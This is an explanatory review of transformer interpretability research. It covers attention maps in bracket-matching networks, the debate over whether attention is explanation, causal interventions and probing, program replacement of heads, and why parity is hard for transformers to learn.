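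The variation also doesn't show how many maps were stack-like. The clearest evidence on this is the maps Wen and colleagues printed, some of which come from networks that differ only in their random seed.

In the experiment that gave the value of 0.24, Wen and colleagues replaced the first layer with fixed vectors, one for each combination of type and depth, and trained only the rest. By the theorem, many different second-layer maps can solve the task in this setting, but training from different seeds produced nearly the same one. They suggest that the fixed first layer constrains the network enough to guide training towards similar solutions. Different learning rates and different ways of encoding type and depth still led to different maps.

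However, networks with the fixed first layer could not have learned the exact stack-like map. The strings "[[]([]" and "[()[[]" show why. Both end with a "]" at depth 2, and both have two earlier opening brackets at depth 2, one "(" and one "[". The "(" is still open in the first string, and the "[" is still open in the second. A stack-like head would have to score the open one higher in each string, but without information about position it gives each bracket the same score in both. Wen and colleagues report that most maps from these networks were not stack-like, but this doesn't show which maps training favours. Only the networks with a trained first layer and a positional encoding test that directly.

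In a larger set of experiments with two or three bracket types, depths of 4 or 8, and two or three layers, the variation increased from layer to layer:

| Layer | Average variation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| 2 | 5.1 to 9.3 |
| 3 (where present) | 23.6 to 25.7 |
| Random maps | 3.33 |

The maps in the first layer hardly differed between seeds, and in the three-layer networks they were close to uniform. This agrees with the first step of Yao and colleagues' construction, which counts depth with uniform attention, but the support is weak because a network can compute many other things from an even average. Since the first-layer maps are nearly the same for all seeds, the variation in the second layer probably comes from differences in the value vectors and feed-forward networks, which the maps do not show.

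### Training for balance

The balance condition also implies that a network that leaves a remainder for each matched pair may do well on short strings but fail on long ones, where the remainders add up. Wen and colleagues tested this on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. They measured each network's balance violation, the average of $S/P$ over all types and depths. Among networks with the fixed first layer, those with larger violations were less accurate on the long strings. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) mentions the same risk for a bracket program extracted from a trained network.

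Wen and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss. For each training string $s$, they put a block $p_r$ of $r$ nested matched pairs in front, with $r$ drawn at random from 1 to $D$. Since the block is balanced, it should not affect the predictions for $s$. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the predictions with and without it:

$$R(s) = \mathbb{E}_{r,\,p_r} \lVert \mathcal{T}(s \mid p_r \oplus s) - \mathcal{T}(s) \rVert_F^2 .$$

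Here $\mathcal{T}$ gives the network's output scores for the positions of $s$, and $\oplus$ joins two strings. The penalty reduced the balance violation and improved accuracy on the long strings. Unlike the attention supervision in Weiss and colleagues' experiments, the penalty doesn't specify any particular attention map.

The improvement fits the theory, but the penalty could also help in other ways. With a maximum depth of 4, it exposes the network to strings with up to eight additional brackets, and it directly rewards the network for ignoring matched pairs at the start. In the experiment with prefixes, the penalty again reduced violations and improved accuracy, but smaller violations no longer predicted better accuracy.

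### How far the result reaches

The theorems show that an attention map need not reveal how a network solves a task, but Wen and colleagues accept that interpretable maps can emerge. They also say that their results do not contradict research that traces the circuit of a particular network. In the uniform network, for example, the map is uninformative, but the value vectors show that matching brackets have opposite values. Wen and colleagues argue that the problem extends to larger transformers, because extra layers can pass on their input unchanged, so adding layers can only add to the set of solutions. That is true of the possible solutions, but it doesn't establish which of them training finds.

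Attention maps that look meaningful can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer network to copy a string of brackets, and it reached over 90 percent accuracy. Copying requires no attention to other positions, because each position already contains the token it has to output. Yet the attention head appeared to attend only to closing brackets, a clear pattern with no obvious connection to the task.

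Other networks did learn something like the stack-following construction. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks with one head per layer, using three seeds, on a language with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. They visualised the attention vectors and found that the first layer attended broadly to compute the depth, and the second used the depth to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses the same language for causal tests.

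The size of the language may explain part of the difference. The construction that makes all matched pairs cancel needs a separate direction for each combination of type and depth. Two types and a depth of 4 need 8 directions, which fit easily into vectors of length 50. Twenty types and a depth of 10 need 200, but Friedman and colleagues' vectors had length only 32. Yao and colleagues' construction retrieves one bracket at a time, and the vector length it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of types. None of these experiments tests this explanation, and it cannot be the only factor, because Ebrahimi and colleagues found stack-like heads in networks with much longer vectors, of length 256.

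An attention map can also help predict behaviour without being part of the mechanism. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 networks to classify strings with one type of bracket. In the training data, a string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of both but are not correctly nested.

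Some networks had a head whose attention, on strings like those in training, separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. These networks were more likely to reject the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. But when the researchers forced all heads to attend uniformly, networks whose head had attended to the violations on the new strings became less accurate, while those whose head had attended to the other positions became more accurate. Both patterns were signs that a network had learned the nesting rule, but only the first helped it apply the rule.

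## Cutting and replacing attention: does the pattern do the work?

An attention map shows how heavily a head weights each position but not what information it takes from that position, so the map alone can't show whether the pattern matters. To test this, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues forced all heads in their bracket networks to attend uniformly. Researchers can also block a single connection, delete a head, or replace its map with one that a program computes.

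### What a map leaves out

Position $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to a head's output at position $i$, but the map shows only $\alpha_{ij}$. Suppose a head at position 3 attends to three tokens as follows:

| Position | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | (0.01, 0) | (0.009, 0) |
| 2 | 0.08 | (5, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| 3 | 0.02 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.1) |

Position 1 has 90 percent of the attention weight, but nearly all of the output, (0.409, 0.1), comes from positions 2 and 3. Setting the value vector at position 1 to zero would only change the output to (0.4, 0.1).

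Blocking the connection to position 1 has a much larger effect. Softmax then gives the other two positions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the output grows tenfold to (4, 1). Attention to position 1 adds no information but keeps the output small, much like the attention to the first token that Elhage and colleagues saw when induction heads had no match. Two causal tests of the same connection can therefore give opposite answers.

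The attention map also doesn't show what earlier layers have mixed into each position, such as the preceding token that layer 1 copies in the induction head, or what the feed-forward networks compute. In bracket and addition networks with uniform attention, the feed-forward networks do much of the computation.

Deleting a head may also have little effect because other heads do the same job. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which Michel and colleagues deleted heads from the language model BERT. Most of its 144 heads contributed very little. But Kadem and Zheng note that if two heads do the same thing, deleting both has a large effect even though deleting either one alone has a small effect. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

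### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already disputing in 2019 whether attention weights explain a prediction, mostly for recurrent networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks were text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

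Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times per text. The prediction often barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the difference they found was close to the maximum possible. In one negative film review, the network attended mostly to "waste", but attending to "was" instead gave the same prediction.

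One exception was when a network predicted from a hospital record that the patient had diabetes. Changing the weights then did change the prediction, probably because a few words decide such cases. Attention was also more informative in simpler networks that process each word separately. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of each word's influence was about 0.65 in these networks, compared with 0.37 in the BiLSTMs. Jain and Wallace suggest that a BiLSTM mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so the weight on "waste" is also partly a weight on other words.

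Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text instead of taking them from a trained network. Reviews in the film dataset average 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so many weightings would be expected to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four stricter tests, all on BiLSTMs with two-way classification tasks.

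They first trained networks with uniform attention. On two news datasets this lowered F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets because a task that doesn't need attention can't show whether attention explains anything. They then trained eight networks with different random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary by seed alone. The weights varied little for short film reviews, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights no longer looked unusual.

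In the third test, they trained an adversary, a complete network that imitates the original's predictions but whose attention weights differ as much as possible from the original's. Finally, they used each network's attention weights in a simple network that sees one word at a time, to test whether the weights identify useful words.

| Dataset | Normal attention | Uniform attention | Adversary | Simple network, normal weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
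|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The adversaries matched the originals' accuracy, so Jain and Wallace were right that very different attention can produce the same predictions. But on three of the four datasets, the adversaries' weights were much less useful to the simple network. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the weights in the last column come from adversaries that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained to differ more from the original attention. At that setting, the diabetes adversary's own score was only 0.690.

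Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide an explanation, but not necessarily the only one. They concede that their adversarial models should make anyone cautious about using attention to find the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

Parts of this carry over to transformers. In layer 1, the vector at each position encodes only its own token and position, as in the simple networks where attention was more informative. From layer 2 on, the vectors mix information from several positions, as in a BiLSTM. But a transformer, unlike a BiLSTM, can move information between positions only through attention, so some of its attention must matter whenever the answer depends on several positions. The theorem on balanced brackets also addresses Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection, since it describes complete networks that produce different attention maps on every input and still solve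 the task.

### Blocking one connection in a bracket network

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* compares an attention pattern with information that probes can read from the same networks. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. They also trained four networks on harder versions with up to 40 types and a depth of 18. They measured accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 positions after the opening brackets they match.

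In the main networks with vectors of length 64, the second layer put between 0.98 and 0.997 of its attention on the last unmatched opening bracket. Uniform attention would put about 0.013 there. The first layer attended broadly. Both layers' attention maps look like those in Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction.

The researchers then blocked the connection to that bracket by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. In the four harder versions, accuracy fell by 96.7 percentage points on average. Blocking a random connection lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

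| Bracket types, maximum depth | Attention to the last unmatched bracket | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the connection blocked (%) | Guessing the type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 0.986 | 99.99 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 30, 14 | 0.983 | 99.81 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 40, 10 | 0.990 | 99.93 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 40, 18 | 0.983 | 99.86 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The remaining accuracy is almost exactly what guessing among the bracket types would give, so the networks had no second route for this information. The random connection is a weak control, though, because it usually carries so little attention that blocking it would change little whatever its role. Blocking the main connection also multiplies all the other weights by about 60 to 100, as in the three-token example, so the head passes on the wrong brackets at full strength.

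A second causal test supports the result. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network made a mistake at the matching closing bracket, then restored the original activations at that position, one stage at a time. Restoring them before the second layer's attention had no effect, and restoring them afterwards corrected every mistake. The researchers note that the perfect recovery is guaranteed, because no information moves between positions after that stage. The lack of recovery before it is more informative, because it shows that the opening bracket's type had not yet reached that position.

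### Readable but not used?

Linear probes could also recover nesting depth from these networks, explaining between 71 and 89 percent of its variation in the harder versions. But erasing the direction the probe found did not reduce the networks' accuracy at all.

They repeated the test with the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. Here they removed several directions at once from the 64-dimensional activations of a main network and compared the damage with that from removing random directions:

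| Directions removed | Change in accuracy, probe's directions (points) | Change in accuracy, random directions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −30.1 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| 16 | −31.6 | −62.5 |
| 32 | −45.8 | −75.1 |

The probe's directions mattered less than random ones, so a probe can succeed by finding information that the rest of the network hardly uses. The researchers describe this as the difference between decodable and causally used information.

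The probes read activations from the final layer, however, and erasing depth there probably comes too late to affect the search for the bracket. Yao and colleagues' construction uses depth only until the second layer's head has found its target, so a network that followed the construction exactly could be unaffected by the erasure.

An experiment in the appendix supports the same conclusion. The researchers removed the probe's directions from the second layer's queries and keys, where those directions could affect the search. Attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on whether they removed 8, 16 or 32 dimensions. They conclude that these directions help to compute the attention pattern. But the number of dimensions suggests that the directions came from the distance probe. The appendix also has no comparison with random directions, which did more damage than the probe's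 in the other test. So it is still unclear whether the head uses depth as the construction does, though the main experiment does not rule this out.

### Different seeds and a test with sentences

One of the networks trained from additional seeds reached similar accuracy with a different circuit, in which the first layer's head had the specialised role instead of the second's. The two-layer construction cannot describe this network, because the construction needs the first layer to compute the depth before any head can search for a bracket. Testing only the second layer would have missed this mechanism.

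The same thing happened in a follow-up with sentences. Four networks of the same design had to choose a singular or plural verb when up to three phrases containing other nouns separated it from its subject. They reached 99.2 to 99.4 percent accuracy. Blocking the second layer's connection from the verb to the subject reduced three of them to chance accuracy. The fourth also moved information about the subject through its first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked the connection in both layers.

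They say the follow-up shows the same gap between the information probes can read and the information the model uses. But to support this, they report only how well probes could read the subject's number and count the distracting nouns, not what happened when they erased this information. The follow-up is therefore clearer evidence for the importance of the connection than for the gap.

### Replacing heads with programs

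If a head's attention pattern follows a simple rule, a program that implements the rule should be able to replace the head. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tested this on pretrained language models in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. For each head, they gave another language model samples of the head's attention on simple children's stories and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the attention map from the text alone. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

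They measured the match between the real map $A$ and the predicted map $\hat A$ by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})} .$$

If a row has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is $0.7 / 1.3$, or 0.54, although the program has put 70 percent of the weight in the right place. The best programs averaged 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama, or about 82, 85 and 88 percent of the weight in the right place. The appendix gives lower averages of 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. BERT, which has no causal mask, was harder to match.

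A program written for a different head fit better than the head's own program in 95.8 percent of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama. The heads' own programs had average scores of only 0.46 in GPT-2 and 0.28 in TinyLlama. General rules such as "attend to the first token" fit many heads well, so a high score does not mean that a program captures what is particular to a head.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' attention maps with the programs' maps, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. They left the value vectors unchanged, so the test covers where a head attends but not what it passes on. Replacing 25 percent of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000 percent within the first 5 to 10 percent of heads replaced.

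Deleting the heads did far less damage than using the wrong programs. A head that mostly attends to a token with a small value vector adds little to the model, but a wrong map can direct it to tokens with large value vectors. This is how blocking a connection in the three-token example increased the output tenfold. Comparing the right programs with wrong ones may therefore overstate how good the right ones are, and deletion is the more demanding baseline.

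In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with the programs preserved perplexity better than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods did not differ until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the heads replaced first attend mainly to the first token and contribute almost nothing.

On six question-answering benchmarks, the models lost little accuracy when programs replaced up to 30 or 40 percent of their heads. This result is too weak to support Hayes and colleagues' inference that the programs can almost completely capture what these heads do, because deleting heads preserved accuracy nearly as well for about the first half of GPT-2's heads and the first third of TinyLlama's. The tests also used only 200 questions per benchmark, so the standard error is about 3.5 points at 50 percent accuracy, and small losses would be hard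 to detect. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama are better evidence that at least some programs reproduce an attention pattern the model needs.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

The result of a causal test also depends on what replaces the deleted part. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from other questions had no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the neurons' constant signal, which carried no detectable information about the particular city.

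Even a careful test may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for explanations of a small feed-forward network, without attention, that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

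Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with algorithms and looking for them in the network. They used causal abstraction, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes as an account of what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. Each variable in the algorithm is matched to a part of the network, and changing both in the same way must give the same result in the algorithm and the network. They found 159 minimal matches that passed this test perfectly.

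An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how two descriptions of the same system can both be exact. One program checks whether $A_1 = A_2$ and whether $A_3 = A_4$, stores both answers, and then checks whether they agree. Another stores the answer to the first check and the final result. The two stored values in either program determine those in the other, so a system that implements one also implements the other if any translation between variables is allowed. Geiger and colleagues therefore discuss which translations to permit, since under loose rules a network would count as having too many representations.

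The counts for XOR may be large partly because the task has only four possible inputs, so many different operations give the same outputs on every possible input. But rival explanations also exist in larger models. Yavuz gave three language models questions that take two steps to answer. One, for example, requires identifying Simba before naming Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question often changed the preferred answer to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

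Different circuits may still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, in which "A B C D … A B C" must continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. As a control, they trained small transformers to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the same methods detected two mechanisms. Many of the 85 XOR circuits could likewise be variants of one mechanism, but this would not resolve conflicts between interpretations of the same circuit.

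*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by some of the same researchers as the XOR study, answers several other objections. It accepts that a network may implement one true algorithm, but argues that researchers can claim to have found it only if their evidence rules out the others. Preferring the simplest explanation helps, though many incompatible circuits remain even among the smallest. The paper largely shares the more practical view that an explanation need only predict and control the network's behaviour, but still recommends that researchers report their uncertainty and run the same analysis on a randomised network.

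It also asks them to state which explanations they considered, and to treat a short list of candidates as an assumption rather than a finding. This applies to comparing trained transformers with theoretical constructions, such as when deciding which of two algorithms a model uses to compose permutations.

More varied interventions can reduce the number of candidate explanations. Suppose a network has two identical pathways, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each pathway alone is a complete and minimal explanation, and neither is simpler than the other. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the answer, but deleting both does, which shows that the network has two. The researchers studying subject–verb agreement needed the same kind of test for their fourth network, whose use of both layers became clear only when they blocked both connections.

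## Parity and other tasks where training misses the construction

Researchers can compare a trained network's attention maps with a construction only if training produces a network that solves the task. Training often fails to do this for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer that solves parity for strings of any length, but they could not train one to do it.

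### The construction on five bits

The network reads the string with a start token added at position 0, and gives its answer at that position. The positional encoding at $i$ contains $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$, where $n$ is the number of tokens including the start token. For the string 10110, $n$ is 6 and the number of 1s, $k$, is 3.

In layer 1, every position attends evenly to all six tokens. The share of 1s is $k/n = 3/6$, and the share of start tokens is $1/n = 1/6$. From these two numbers and $i/n$, the feed-forward network at position $i$ computes a marker:

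$$m_i = \frac{\max(0,\,k-i-1) - 2\max(0,\,k-i) + \max(0,\,k-i+1)}{n} .$$

The marker is $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. At position 2 it is $(0 - 2 + 2)/6 = 0$, and at position 3 it is $(0 - 0 + 1)/6 = 1/6$. The marked position now gives the count, so layer 2 only has to compute whether that position is odd or even.

It does this with two heads that both average the marker. One gives more weight to odd positions. The other gives more weight to even positions and reverses the marker's sign. With attention scores of 1 and −1, the start token attends as follows:

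| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marker after layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2, first head | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 |
| Layer 2, second head | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 |

The first head returns $0.294/6 = 0.049$ and the second returns $-0.040/6 = -0.007$. Their sum is 0.042, and a positive sum means "odd". In the string 10100, the marker moves to position 2 and the sum becomes −0.042. If $n$ is odd, there are more even positions than odd ones and the sums are less symmetric, but the sign is still correct.

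The predicted maps are the same for all 32 five-bit strings because no attention score depends on the bits' values. As in the bracket network with uniform attention, someone who saw only the maps could not tell what the network computes.

The construction always gives the right answer, but with low confidence. A sum of 0.042 corresponds to a probability of 51.1 percent for "odd". For even $n$ the sum has size $2\tanh(1)/n^2$, which for 999 bits is about 1.5 millionths. Hahn proved in 2020 that something like this low confidence is unavoidable under certain assumptions, because changing one symbol can change a transformer's output only by an amount of order $1/n$. Chiang and Cholak avoided the limit with layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its spread and so enlarges even a tiny difference to a fixed size. This works for all lengths only if $\epsilon$, the small constant that software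 adds to the denominator to prevent division by zero, is set to zero.

### What training finds instead

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as the construction. These did not learn parity, and neither did networks with many other settings.

To see why, they took the constructed network and varied a single weight, which layer 1 uses to compute $k/n$. At the correct value of 1, accuracy was perfect and the loss was zero. Around that value, the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent could hardly return to it. The oscillation comes from the formula for the marker. If the weight is 1.002, a count of 500 becomes 501, and the marker lands on a position of the wrong parity. With only three 1s, the weight would have to reach 1.33 to cause the same error, so the solution becomes more fragile as strings get longer.

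*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) distinguishes failing to fit the training data from failing on longer strings. Chiang and Cholak found a clear case of the second failure in a much simpler task, reporting the first bit of a string. Networks learned it easily, but those trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing when tested at length 1,000. In the constructed solution, the other positions contribute nothing because their values are exactly zero, which is unlikely after training from random weights. If those values are not zero, a simple one-layer version needs an attention score above $\log(n-1)$ for the first bit. This threshold is 2.2 at length 10 and 6.9 at length 1,000, and fitting the shorter strings only requires exceeding the lower one. Multiplying all attention scores by $\log n$ solved the problem at every training length Chiang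 and Cholak tried, but it does not solve parity.

### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that a network may fail because it is too small, or because a rugged loss landscape keeps gradient descent from reaching a solution that exists. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) developed the second explanation into a theorem. The theorem uses the sensitivity of a string, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of length $n$.

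| Function | Average sensitivity at $n = 5$ | Growth with $n$ | Strings of length 5 by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 5 | $n$ | all 32 have 5 |
| Majority | 1.875 | of order $\sqrt{n}$ | 12 have 0, 20 have 3 |
| First bit | 1 | constant | all 32 have 1 |

Flipping any one bit changes the parity, but it changes the majority only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. At 101 bits, the average sensitivity is therefore 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

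Attention averages over the whole string and so dilutes each bit. For every single flip to reverse the answer, something has to amplify tiny differences, and in a transformer with moderate weights only layer normalisation can do it. Hahn and Rofin call the combined amplification of all layers the blowup and prove that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Blowup}(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\text{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n} ,$$

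where $\text{as}_n(f)$ is the average sensitivity, $H$ is the number of heads and $C$ depends on the size of the weights. For parity the right-hand side grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$, so longer strings need larger weights or more amplification. For majority it stays bounded.

Large amplification requires vectors whose entries are almost equal before normalisation, since the layer divides by their spread. A small random change to the weights usually pulls the entries apart, and most of the amplification disappears. To measure this, Hahn and Rofin add a random change $\Delta$ of size $\rho$ to the weights $\theta$ and define sharpness as the mean squared change in the output $T$:

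$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\lVert \Delta \rVert = \rho} \big( T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x) \big)^2 .$$

For a network that outputs 1 or −1, they prove that as $n$ grows, sharpness is eventually at least about $\text{as}_n(f)/n$, however small $\rho$ is. The bound requires the vectors' dimension to be more than 12 times the number of layers, and it is weakened by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. For parity, $\text{as}_n(f)/n$ is 1, which is the error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. For majority, it goes to zero as $n$ grows. Every transformer that computes parity on long strings therefore has the fragility that Chiang and Cholak saw in one weight of one construction.

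In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and the first bit, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Hahn and Rofin analysed only the runs that converged. In 39 runs on strings of 25 bits, the loss on parity fell to zero at the moment sharpness jumped. Transformers can therefore learn parity at a fixed, short length.

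Intermediate steps remove the difficulty. If a network writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Sharpness stayed low in this version of the task, even at lengths around 300.

Hahn and Rofin note limits to their theorem. It describes very long strings without specifying how long, covers only networks without a causal mask, and describes the loss landscape rather than the path training takes through it.

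### From an average to the full profile

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with the sensitivity profile, which counts the strings at each sensitivity, as in the last column of the table. It considers networks with $L$ layers, vectors of length $D$ and random weights, with $\epsilon$ set to zero. With probability 1, such a network has at least $N^{(D-1)/(2L) - 5}$ strings of sensitivity 0 for all sufficiently large lengths $N$. Parity has none, so the weights that compute it at all lengths with a fixed margin of confidence have zero volume in the space of all weights, and random initialization will almost surely not produce them.

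The same is true of the first-bit task, which also has no strings of sensitivity 0, but transformers learn that task reliably at moderate lengths, including in Kövér and colleagues' experiments. This criterion puts parity and the first bit in the same class, although average sensitivity separates them. It also gives no information about short strings. For two layers and vectors of length 128, the formula gives $N^{26.75}$, which at 200 bits is more than the total number of strings of that length.

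Majority has exponentially many strings of sensitivity 0, so the theorem does not exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights computing it have positive volume. In their experiments, networks trained on majority had roughly the right sensitivities, near 0 and near half the string length, but networks trained on parity did not reach the sensitivities that parity requires. The theorem concerns randomly drawn weights, though, and gradient descent moves towards regions that a random draw would miss. Zero volume alone therefore does not prove that a function is unlearnable, although the paper concludes that it does.

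### Seven theories, nineteen tasks

Parity is one of 19 tasks on which Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with experiments. Six of the theories concern expressivity, and the seventh, sensitivity, is the only one that concerns learning.

One of the six is C-RASP, a programming language in which the only way to move information between positions is to count how many positions so far satisfy a condition. Every C-RASP program compiles into a causal transformer with uniform attention, but the language has no operation for finding a position by its content.

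Altabaa and colleagues tested whether small transformers could learn each task at lengths up to 256, whether networks trained on lengths up to 32 stayed accurate up to 256, and whether five pretrained language models could solve the tasks without writing out their reasoning. The table gives the number of correct predictions. The last row is a baseline calculated from the same results.

| Theory | Predicts success if | Same length as in training | Longer inputs | Language models |
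|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | a causal transformer with hard attention can solve the task | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | circuits of constant depth with AND, OR and NOT gates can solve it | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | the same circuits with added threshold gates can solve it | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | a C-RASP program can solve it | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
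| MPC | Massively Parallel Computation needs a constant number of rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | a constant amount of information has to pass from any first part of the input to the rest | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | average sensitivity grows more slowly than length | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always predict failure | – | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

Predictions that a task is hard were correct more often than predictions that it is easy. In the first experiment, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. Altabaa and colleagues explain that "easy" predictions usually come from a construction, which training is not guaranteed to find. For some theories, "easy" means only that no proof rules the task out.

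The choice of tasks also contributes to the difference, because networks failed on 11 of the 19. TC⁰ and MPC, under which 17 tasks count as easy, were slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicts failure. For the language models, that rule was more accurate than all seven theories. These models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and they were not allowed to write out their reasoning. That restriction made a large difference, since GPT-5 with reasoning switched on solved most of the tasks at the largest size tested, 128.

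Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO wrongly predict that majority is hard because they assume hard attention, which cannot count. C-RASP wrongly predicts that one-hop induction is hard because it lacks lookup by content. Altabaa and colleagues proved that for one family of lookup tasks with a size parameter $m$, a single softmax head needs vectors of length proportional to $m$, while any C-RASP program must have size at least on the order of $2^m/m$.

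### A correct prediction with the wrong reason

Theories based on star-free languages, AC⁰, C-RASP and sensitivity all predict that transformers will fail on parity, and the trained networks did fail. The first three predict failure because parity lies outside the class of languages each one describes, but the construction proves that softmax transformers can express parity.

The training results also suggest that limited expressivity is unlikely to be the problem. Networks trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings reached only 49.7 to 59.1 percent accuracy on the training data, although they could have succeeded by memorising the answers for the 256 possible strings. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main obstacle and suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real mechanism.

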